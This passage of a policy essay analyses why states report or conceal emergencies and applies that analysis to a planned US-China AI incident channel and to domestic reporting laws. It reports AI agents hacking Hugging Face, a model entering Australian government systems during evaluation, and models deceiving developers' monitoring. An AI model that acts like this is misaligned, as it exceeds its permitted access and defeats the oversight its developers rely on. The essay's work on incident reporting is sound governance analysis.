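In a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff, both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so sustaining them requires the threat of a harsher punishment. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of returning to them forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

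For notification, depth is the difference between what a state must disclose and what it would have disclosed anyway. The enforcement view predicts that states will keep duties that require little of them and break those that would harm their interests, unless they would lose at least as much from a breach as they would gain. A court or a rival's retaliation could impose that loss. The theory would be seriously weakened if states often made disclosures that hurt them when they could have avoided doing so without penalty.

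States seem to have drafted the Early Notification Convention to be easy to comply with, giving it a loose trigger and an exception for weapons. The 2005 health regulations demanded more of states but added no penalty. Downs and colleagues would therefore expect more breaches of the health regulations. The record suggests this is the case, though serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a fair comparison.

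### The wish to be trusted later

A state that others trust can get more in return for its promises. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that states therefore have a reason to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them in the short run. How much trust a state loses by breaking a promise depends on what other governments expected.

Suppose hiding an accident would save a state 8 units. Other governments expect a trusted state to give up as much as 10 to keep its word, and a distrusted state no more than 5, so they expect only the trusted state to report the accident. If the trusted state hides it, they trust it less. If the distrusted state hides it, its reputation does not suffer, but it could gain trust by reporting. If hiding would save only 2, they expect both states to report, and neither gains trust by doing so.

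In the threshold model of reporting, lost trust is part of *k*, the penalty for concealment. Guzman's argument implies that *k* is larger for states with good reputations and for those that expect to negotiate many more agreements.

Reputation matters most in treaties with many members, where no single state has much reason to punish a breach. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), an Opinio Juris blog post on a later book by Guzman, notes that the book treats retaliation and reciprocity as weak tools in such treaties.

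But a breach may do little damage to a state's reputation in other fields. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that states have several reputations. A breach of one agreement should reduce trust in another only if similar pressures affect compliance with both and the offender values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A government that hides an outbreak to protect tourism gives its neighbors reason to doubt its next outbreak report, but little reason to doubt its missile notices, which do not affect tourism and may prevent a war.

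Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen the incentive to comply in some fields, because good conduct elsewhere no longer makes up for a breach. This argument works better for launch notices than for accidents, because a country that tests missiles every year regularly adds to its record and benefits from it, while a government that hides a reactor accident may not have another to report for decades.

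### When states report on themselves

All three theories depend on how others learn what a state has done. Dai, a political scientist, contrasts the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, which has its own inspections, with human rights treaties, which rely on governments to report on themselves. Notification duties also rely on self-reporting, except where WHO can follow up a rumor.

Ronald Mitchell, who studies environmental treaties, distinguishes disclosure policies, which tell the public what an actor is doing, from educational policies, which teach the actor about its own behavior (*Transparency for governance*, 2011). China's disease reporting network was educational, because it was meant to tell Beijing what its own hospitals were seeing, whereas notifying WHO is disclosure. A state may welcome information about itself and still resist sharing it, which is one reason shortening internal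 delay need not shorten disclosure delay.

Mitchell's best-known evidence concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. A port inspector can check for separate tanks at any time, but has to catch a discharge while it is happening.

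Downs and colleagues point out that the new rules also brought a much heavier penalty. A port could detain a tanker without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Because inspection improved and penalties rose together, the case can't show how well inspection would have worked alone.

An emergency notice is more like the old discharge limit, because compliance depends on what someone does at a particular moment. Inspectors can check in advance that a country has radiation monitors and a working reporting network. Those checks can help reduce internal delays, but they can't make a minister send the notice.

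Regular self-reports also give outsiders an occasion to challenge a government. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, a study of the UN convention against torture, Creamer and Simmons (2019) point to campaign groups that gather their own information around each review and to the press coverage that follows. Accidents are unscheduled, so nobody has a competing account ready when the first notice is due.

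Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments often keep quiet about other states' violations to protect their own intelligence sources or commercial secrets. They suggest that international organizations can help by receiving such evidence in confidence. Without such an arrangement, a state that conceals an accident may face neither a penalty nor a loss of trust, as when the CIA kept secret what it knew about Kyshtym.

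### The theories against the cases

In the table, "yes" means the theory would have led an observer to expect the outcome. Hindsight biases these judgments toward "yes." No clear duty covered K-219 or the Kursk, so those two cases test the motives each theory assumes more than they test compliance.

| Case | Outcome | Managerial | Enforcement | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-219, 1986 | Moscow told Washington within about a day | No prediction | Yes | Yes |
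| Plague in India, 1994 | Officials declared it at once, at great cost | Yes | No | Partly |
| Kursk, 2000 | The navy announced the loss after two days and gave a false date | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Japan gave notice within hours but was slow to explain the severity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Russia denied being the source | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | China gave early notice but held back key facts | Partly | Yes | No |
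| Omicron, 2021 | South Africa reported promptly and faced travel bans | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| India's stray missile, 2022 | India gave Pakistan no prompt warning | Yes | No | Partly |
| New START notices, 2023 | Russia stopped sending them | No | Partly | Partly |
| Launch notices after 2023 | Russia and the United States continued | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three theories do about equally well. Fukushima and the launch notices fit all of them and so are no help in choosing.

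India's two cases fit the enforcement view poorly. In 1994 officials reported plague without waiting for laboratory results, though they could have waited a week without penalty. In 2022 India did not call Pakistan about the missile, even though the risk of a military response should have been a strong incentive to do so. The managerial view explains both cases better, because plague was clearly a reportable disease, while none of India's agreements with Pakistan clearly covered an unarmed cruise missile.

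South Africa would have gained little by hiding Omicron, because foreign laboratories would probably have found the variant before long. Its report is therefore a weaker example of costly disclosure without a penalty for silence than it appears.

### K-219 and the Kursk

No clear duty covered either submarine, so unclear rules can't explain why Moscow disclosed the fire on K-219 faster than the loss of the Kursk. Weak capacity may explain part of the Kursk delay, but not the false date.

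The risks of detection and of a dangerous misunderstanding explain more, and both were greater for K-219. They fit the enforcement view, since silence would not have hidden the accident and might have brought a harsh response.

But Gorbachev also valued Reagan's thanks and had a summit coming up, which supports the reputational view. Nobody in the Politburo record mentioned the 1971 accidents agreement, so legal habit probably played little part.

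Moscow gave notice about the Komsomolets in 1989, when no summit was imminent. That is compatible with the reputational view, because a government that expects to negotiate with the West for years has reason to protect its reputation between summits too. Better evidence would come from a submarine that sank unseen while its government was seeking an important agreement. The reputational view predicts that the government would give notice, while the enforcement view predicts that it would stay silent.

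### China after 2003

After SARS, China made the reforms a managerial scholar would have recommended. Both delays were shorter in the COVID-19 outbreak, though partly because of leaked notices.

It is harder to blame weak capacity for what China withheld. Chayes and Chayes could argue that Beijing lacked control over officials in Wuhan, and that this is a form of weak capacity. That is fair for the missing case reports, but the national health ministry ordered the genome withheld. If deliberate orders also counted as weak capacity, no evidence could count against the theory.

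The enforcement view fits better, because the new regulations required more of China without increasing the consequences of silence. The reputational view fits worst, because China's leaders had promised openness after SARS and spent years showing they meant it, so they had trust to lose. Perhaps they valued that trust less than calm at home, but that explanation is too easy to invoke unless someone can measure both.

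All three theories also treat the state as one actor. A hospital director in Wuhan had more to fear from the local party than from WHO, and was not responsible for protecting China's reputation abroad. The enforcement view can account for this if it includes penalties imposed within the state, which in China often fell on the person who spoke up.

### Launch notices and the ruthenium cloud

In *Good News About Compliance and Co-operation*, an abridged reprint of their article, Downs and colleagues note that the hotline and launch notice agreements do not directly regulate weapons. They would not be surprised that such shallow agreements survived.

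The New START notices are more revealing. Russia had sent them for years, so neither confusion nor weak capacity explains its decision to stop. The decision also counts against a simple enforcement account, because Russia stopped even though it knew it might lose the American notices in return. Downs and Jones best explain why the launch notices continued. Russia could break an agreement it had come to value less without casting doubt on its commitment to one that protected it from a mistaken attack.

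They also distinguish reputation from linkage. Reputation matters when a state doubts a partner's reliability and becomes more careful where a breach could hurt it. Linkage means withholding cooperation in one field to force a change in another, as Russia did when it demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine before the notices could resume.

Russia faced few consequences for the ruthenium release, and each theory can explain why. The convention defined loosely when a state must notify others, no penalty followed, and few governments are likely to have expected Moscow to admit an accident at Mayak. In Guzman's theory, a denial that other states expect does little harm to a state's reputation.

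In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. Chayes and Chayes treat it as a rare deliberate violation. Moscow claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to resolving the violation, and it could keep pointing to the radar as evidence. The ruthenium cloud, by contrast, was gone within weeks, and nobody offered Russia anything for admitting where it came from.

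### Evidence that would separate them

Worsnop's findings on outbreak reports, and to a lesser extent the African data, count against a purely managerial account, because capacity alone did not explain how quickly countries reported. But neither distinguishes the effect of fear of losses from that of concern for reputation, since both can affect a government that has the facts but hesitates to report them.

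Records of what officials discussed before they decided would help most in testing these theories. Under the managerial view, we would expect officials to argue about what the rule means and what has happened. Under the enforcement view, we would expect them to ask who will find out and what the consequences will be, as Dobrynin did over Chernobyl. If reputation matters, we would expect them to mention future negotiations. Such records are scarce, and the Soviet ones come from a few unusual meetings.

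The reputational view could also be tested by looking at what happens after a state conceals an emergency. If Russia lost trust over the ruthenium cloud, countries buying its reactors should have asked for stricter reporting terms since 2017 than they did before. If China lost trust over COVID-19, other governments should now react sooner to rumors of disease there, without waiting for Beijing to confirm them. If Downs and Jones are right, these losses of trust should not have reduced confidence in the two countries' missile notices.

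## AI incident reporting as it now stands

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Their public statements do not specify when either government must use the line.

### What the two governments have agreed

Earlier government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to how the governments had staffed the talks.

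The two countries tried again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither leader announced an incident line then.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

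Both governments confirmed the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. The White House fact sheet of 25 September announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", although the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference probably means little now, but in a later dispute an American official could argue that "SI incidents" covers only the most advanced models.

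*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Military AI accidents might therefore be reported through a different line from other AI accidents, or the two sides might expect to use different lines, so that one sends a report on a line the other isn't monitoring.

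Bessent gave the fullest public description in a speech on 10 November, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes. Either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The September proposal instead covered threats to national security, whether or not they involved the sender's models. Suppose criminals in a third country use a Chinese model with downloadable weights to attack an American bank. Under the November description, China would be the one to send the alert, although the model's developer may not know who is running it.

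Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. These were American expectations, and China's public summary did not list testing among the subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026,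 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That agreement limits how armies use AI but would not oblige either side to report a failure.

### What is not public

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

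The public texts do not yet require either government to notify the other of AI incidents. The governments have promised to build a channel for this, and Bessent's speech describes how either side could use it. Washington and Moscow were in a similar position between 1963, when they set up their hotline, and 1971, when they signed the accidents agreement.

The word "serious" sets no threshold that an outsider could check. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even the definition of a frontier model, one of the most advanced systems, was unsettled that summer. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly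 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first meeting to cover such basic terms.

"Promptly" is no more precise than "forthwith" in the Early Notification Convention, and it appears in an American speech, not in the joint commitment. The statements also do not specify whether the receiving government may ask questions, must keep the answers confidential or may pass the warning to its own companies. Whether companies may receive the warning matters because a description of how a model failed may help a rival attack or copy the model. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent made the proposal, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models. China denied the accusation.

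Staffing matters because an unanswered line is useless. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The State Department already has a center that handles missile notices around the clock, but Bessent, who has led the AI talks, runs the Treasury Department.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is more hopeful in the same article. Sun argues that the channel requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but does not require them to trust each other first. The launch notices between Russia and the United States support this argument, at least for messages that protect the sender. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable but questions whether the governments will use it effectively.

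### The domestic rules that would feed the channel

Private companies build most of the leading models, so a government can often pass on only what a company has told it. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as missing from the proposed alert system. Domestic reporting laws could partly fill that gap, but lawmakers wrote them for other purposes.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

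- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

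The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The first three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. If a model copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if it fit the fourth kind. The law would therefore often not require developers to report near misses.

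New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for large developers.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, depending on the harm. The code also asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's end, much as the health regulations require further information after the first notice. Meta refused to sign the code, so the deadlines do not bind every large developer.

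China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general, not specifically to AI incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, companies that run networks must report the more serious incidents to the cyberspace regulator's provincial office, which must inform the national office within an hour if the incident is major. These rules might not cover a model that deceived its developers inside a laboratory without disrupting any network or leaking data. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also lists AI security among the risks officials must prepare for.

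| Rule | First recipient | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | 2 days after the developer learns that its model was involved |
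| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code, death of a person | EU AI Office | 10 days |
| EU code, other serious harm | EU AI Office | 15 days |
| China, critical infrastructure | The sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour |
| China, other companies' networks | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

The American deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. A company can therefore postpone the deadline by investigating slowly, as a health ministry can by delaying its assessment of an outbreak.

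### From a company to a rival government

Suppose engineers at a Californian company notice on day 0 that a model's activity logs look wrong. On day 5 they conclude that the model has been deceiving their monitoring system in a way that meets the fourth test. The company reports to the Office of Emergency Services on day 20, the state forwards the report to the federal government on day 24, and the federal government alerts China on day 26. Internal delay is 24 days and disclosure delay is two, yet the company has met California's deadline and nobody has broken a promise to China.

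The delay could be even longer because SB 53 allows state officials to send incident reports to the federal government but does not require it. Officials must first weigh trade secrets and national security, and they could lawfully decide not to send a report. The company could also contact the federal government directly on the first day, and in a grave emergency it probably would.

In China, a comparable report of a major network incident should reach the national regulator within about five hours of discovery. That is a much shorter deadline, but an AI company that depends on local officials for permits and funding may consult them before reporting, as Wuhan's hospitals did.

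None of these domestic rules requires a government to pass a company's report to a rival government. Whether it does so depends entirely on the channel, and neither government has publicly named the offices responsible for it.

### Two incidents involving OpenAI's models

Lim and Kok report that in July 2026, two months before the governments agreed on the channel, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Washington had not promised to notify Beijing of such an event, so the breach can serve only as a baseline for how states behave without a notification duty, as Chernobyl does for nuclear accidents. It also shows how differently the domestic rules treat the same event.

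The EU code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that had signed it would have five days to report one if the AI Act covered the model involved. Under California's SB 53, the same attack would not be reportable if it injured nobody and caused less than catastrophic damage, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth test describes.

China would have had a reason to want a warning about the breach, since Chinese laboratories publish their own models on Hugging Face. Bessent's phrase, serious incidents involving a country's own models, seems to cover it. But the American government could have answered that an attack by one Western company's software on another Western company did not concern Beijing, and nothing in the public texts would have contradicted that answer.

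OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models had entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. On those facts, California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to Australia.

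Australia could at least check OpenAI's statement against its own server records. The victim of an intrusion holds some of the evidence, unlike a country downwind of a damaged reactor. If a model deceives its developer without touching anyone else's computers, a foreign government has no such records to check.

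## What the record predicts for AI emergency notices between rivals

Washington and Beijing will probably use their AI incident channel to warn each other promptly when an accident might look like an attack, but will probably send few warnings about models that misbehave inside a laboratory. This forecast is based on how states have handled emergencies involving reactors, viruses and missiles, so it may be less reliable where AI emergencies differ from those.

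### How AI emergencies differ from earlier ones

The people who first knew about the Chernobyl explosion worked for the Soviet state, but the engineers who understand a leading AI model usually work for a private company. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments have the power to manage a crisis. A company can close the gap by calling the government, but the steel company at Algeciras suspected a problem for a week before it did so.

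Radiation and infected travelers cross borders, but an incident involving an unreleased model may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs.

A warning can also give a rival technical secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a US-led effort to build very powerful AI, recommends telling China if the project pauses training because of an imminent catastrophe, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities. The evidence most likely to convince China would also be the most useful to a Chinese laboratory that wanted those capabilities. China would also learn from the pause that it had time to catch up.

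All of this makes disclosure less likely. In the threshold model of reporting, suppose a government loses 10 units from hostile reactions if news of an incident gets out, and another 5 from the secrets a proper report reveals, for a total of 15. If the government conceals the incident and the news leaks, it keeps its secrets but loses the same 10 plus a penalty of 5 for concealment. The total is again 15, so the government gains nothing by reporting even if a leak is certain.

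The result changes when the rival might mistake the incident for an attack. If that mistake would add 40 to the government's loss from being found out, the total loss is 55, and the government should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 15/55, about 0.27. A rival whose power grid has just failed will certainly investigate but may not trace the cause.

AI companies may also leak more than a closed Soviet city did. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 about the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees willing to sign such a letter might tell a journalist about an accident. A government may also want foreign help. Xiao notes that a Chinese model with downloadable weights helped contain the OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face breach.

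Experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The short window gives the sender a strong reason to explain at once, but no cabinet can approve a message in that time.

### The calls that Beijing did not answer

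The United States and China announced a presidential phone link in April 1998. A year later, American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026). After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.

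The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their defense ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered its airspace, Defense Minister Wei Fenghe refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's call on that link. The Chinese ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". American officials had thought the link was meant for such events.

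The 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing is the closest precedent for an American notice about an AI agent that has damaged Chinese systems, because Washington was trying to explain its own mistake. It suggests that a prompt notice may go unanswered. These cases are much weaker evidence of whether China would send a notice about its own accident, since the Americans were the ones calling in each of them.

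Freeman and McFarland offer three explanations. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American risk-taking near China, much as seatbelts might encourage a driver to speed. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage. And no lower-level official wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based partly on joint simulations, adds that the leaders first want to agree on how the crisis began and who is to blame. American officials tend to read the delay as hostile.

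China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* argues that Beijing's silence is more a deliberate choice than a matter of procedure, and that Beijing answers when it fears events could get out of hand. A call in the fall of 2020 supports this. General Mark Milley used the defense link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. Beijing had feared an attack and seemed glad of the assurance.

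Better equipment won't end the silence if it is a tactic, but if slow approval is the problem, leaders could authorize some replies to AI emergency notices in advance. China's border with India offers some evidence that slow approval is the problem, because commanders there can call each other immediately, without the 48-hour response window that China Brief describes for other Chinese hotlines. But those officers face each other across a disputed line and may need an answer that day, so the example also fits with Beijing answering when it sees immediate danger.

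Sun Chenghao is more hopeful, arguing that the AI channel requires only that both sides acknowledge a shared vulnerability. According to Lim and Kok, Sun adds that agreed contacts and classes of incident would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Unofficial talks give this view some support. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds on AI and security since 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

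But those talks rarely require anyone to admit an accident. Shared vulnerability gives a government a good reason to want warnings from its rival, but a weaker reason to send them. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders worry more about a reckless American laboratory than about their own companies. If so, Beijing will value the channel mainly for the warnings it receives. Sun is probably right about why the two governments could agree on a channel, and Freeman and McFarland are probably right about why it may then go unused. Governments keep sending launch notices because the notices also protect the sender. An AI notice protects its sender mainly when silence could lead to retaliation.

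### Predictions for each step

**Noticing the incident.** Developers will often learn of serious incidents late, sometimes from the victim. Participants at a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, described in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, observed that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Some incidents leave no sign in a developer's systems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its proposed rules on ten incidents. In one, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted false stories for AI models to learn from. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors found the network.

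This prediction deserves only moderate confidence. Chinese doctors failed to report unexplained pneumonia partly because many did not know the reporting system existed, but an AI company can search its logs automatically. An agent that breaks into another company's servers should be easier to spot than a slow campaign of false stories.

Companies will be slow to report an incident to their national government unless it is already obvious or the law sets a short deadline. TEPCO told the Japanese authorities about the power loss at Fukushima within five minutes, but everyone already knew about the earthquake. Wuhan's hospitals, by contrast, consulted local officials first. American AI companies also have reason to hesitate because state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The Quincy Institute expects lower-level officials in China to delay reporting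 bad news for fear of punishment.

A company may also not know whom to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy. A report might reach a technical agency that understands it but can't act on it, or a security official who can act on it but doesn't understand it. Delay inside the state can be predicted with high confidence because it appears in almost every well-documented case.

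**Deciding whether it counts.** Governments will read a vague notification trigger narrowly. This is also a high-confidence prediction, at least while the United States and China have no agreed list of incidents. Japan reported Fukushima under the voluntary article of the Early Notification Convention, and India could argue that none of its agreements with Pakistan covered an unarmed cruise missile. The term "serious AI incident" is at least as open to interpretation. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster called for distinguishing genuine security threats from mere technological competition. An official could use that distinction to dismiss an American warning or to avoid sending a Chinese one.

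Governments will warn early when staying silent could make an incident look like an attack, and late or never when the news would reveal a weakness or a technical lead. Moscow reported the fire on the submarine K-219 within about a day, but has never fully explained the explosion at Nyonoksa. India's failure to warn Pakistan about its stray missile is a serious exception, so confidence in an early warning should be moderate, and lower for China, where the leaders would have to approve the message. Silence about a contained incident in an unreleased model is easier to predict, unless an employee discloses it.

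The first notice of an AI emergency will probably be short and mostly accurate, with details of the cause and severity coming late. Soviet officials hid the design faults at Chernobyl after admitting the accident, and China held back the coronavirus genome after reporting the outbreak. AI companies will have commercial secrets as well as reputations to protect, so there is little reason to expect them or their governments to be more open. Outsiders will also struggle to check the explanation if they can't examine the model.

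### Three proposals

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues for an early-warning system closer to disease surveillance than to the Cold War hotline. Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI risk is not limited to a few states, kept in known places or controlled by a chain of command. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang describes the planned US-China channel as, for now, little more than a line between Bessent and He Lifeng.

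The comparison with disease outbreaks works best for models with downloadable weights. Any competent laboratory can study them, as it can study a virus once it has a sample. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so foreign scientists would depend on the developer's account. Disease surveillance also relies on WHO. The United States has left WHO and might not accept a similar body for AI, and China withheld key facts about COVID-19 even when WHO asked for them.

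Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University focus on military accidents, according to AsiaOne. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Jiang proposes similar limits and a military hotline that one government could use to tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

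The hotline is meant for the situation in which states have most often volunteered a warning. The effect of the limits is harder to judge. If both sides had promised never to let AI launch such attacks, an autonomous attack would look more like an accident. But reporting it would also mean admitting a broken promise, which would give a state more reason to stay silent. The military line is also the one that Beijing refused to answer in 2023.

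*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes something much more modest. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare ways of testing and controlling models, without bargaining or red lines, and might promise to contact each other about urgent developments. Governments could easily keep such a promise because it requires so little. An engineer in Beijing would benefit from knowing whom to call in Washington, but would still need permission to call.

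In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding shared definitions, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. Their model is a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. The proposal comes closer to what an emergency requires, but Freeman and McFarland note that China usually suspends routine military contacts during a crisis. A dialogue therefore can't replace a communication line that both sides have agreed to keep open.

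The best starting point is probably Jiang's hotline, combined with a duty, borrowed from disease surveillance, to answer questions about outsiders' reports. The technical meetings could support both by settling definitions in advance.

### Which design features have worked before

Routine test messages keep a line working, as they do between Washington and Moscow. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for getting into the habit of talking before the first emergency. But practice is less reliable at getting a state to use the line when an emergency comes, as India's stray missile showed.

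Whether states keep sending routine notices also depends on what the notices contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries notify each other before large training runs. Such notices would mainly help a rival measure the sender's progress, much like the New START notices that Russia stopped sending. Notices of planned cyber exercises with autonomous agents would be easier to sustain, because they would protect the sender from a mistaken response.

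No-fault wording could help companies more than governments. The European Commission's reporting template for AI incidents makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company that fears lawsuits, but no disclaimer would have stopped the panic that followed India's plague report. Neutral wording is still useful between Washington and Beijing because it lets a government send a notice before it has decided who was to blame.

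Fixed deadlines make it clear when a government is late. China seems to have answered WHO's question about Wuhan a day late, which outsiders can judge only because the health regulations set a 24-hour limit. The evidence that deadlines make governments faster is weaker, since public communication about outbreaks did not speed up significantly after the regulations took effect in 2007. For AI emergencies, the deadline should run from the company's first report, so that a government can't gain time by assessing slowly.

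A duty to answer questions about outside reports has a better record. It forced at least an initial reply from China in 2020 and from Tanzania in 2019, although neither reply was complete. An AI version could let either government ask about an incident based on evidence from a victim, an employee or a journalist. Each side would worry that the other might use questions to learn secrets, so they could limit the required answer to whether an incident happened, whether it was continuing and how to stop it.

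The duty to notify should not depend on proven harm, because a developer who detects a theft may never see the damage. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes immediate notice when someone steals a model's weights, when a developer loses control of a model, or when a model helps someone toward a weapon of mass destruction. These triggers resemble the health regulations' rule that a single case of smallpox requires notice, and they leave an official less room to explain an incident away.

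Limits on retaliation would, in theory, encourage reporting the most, because in the threshold model milder reactions make reporting worthwhile even when discovery is much less likely. The health regulations try to limit reactions to outbreaks, but many states have imposed barriers anyway. Two governments could enforce a limit more easily than 190 could, since each could answer a breach in kind. But Beijing would have good reason to doubt a Treasury promise not to retaliate, since Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies during 2026 and the promise would not stop Congress or a state prosecutor from acting.

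### An agent that escapes

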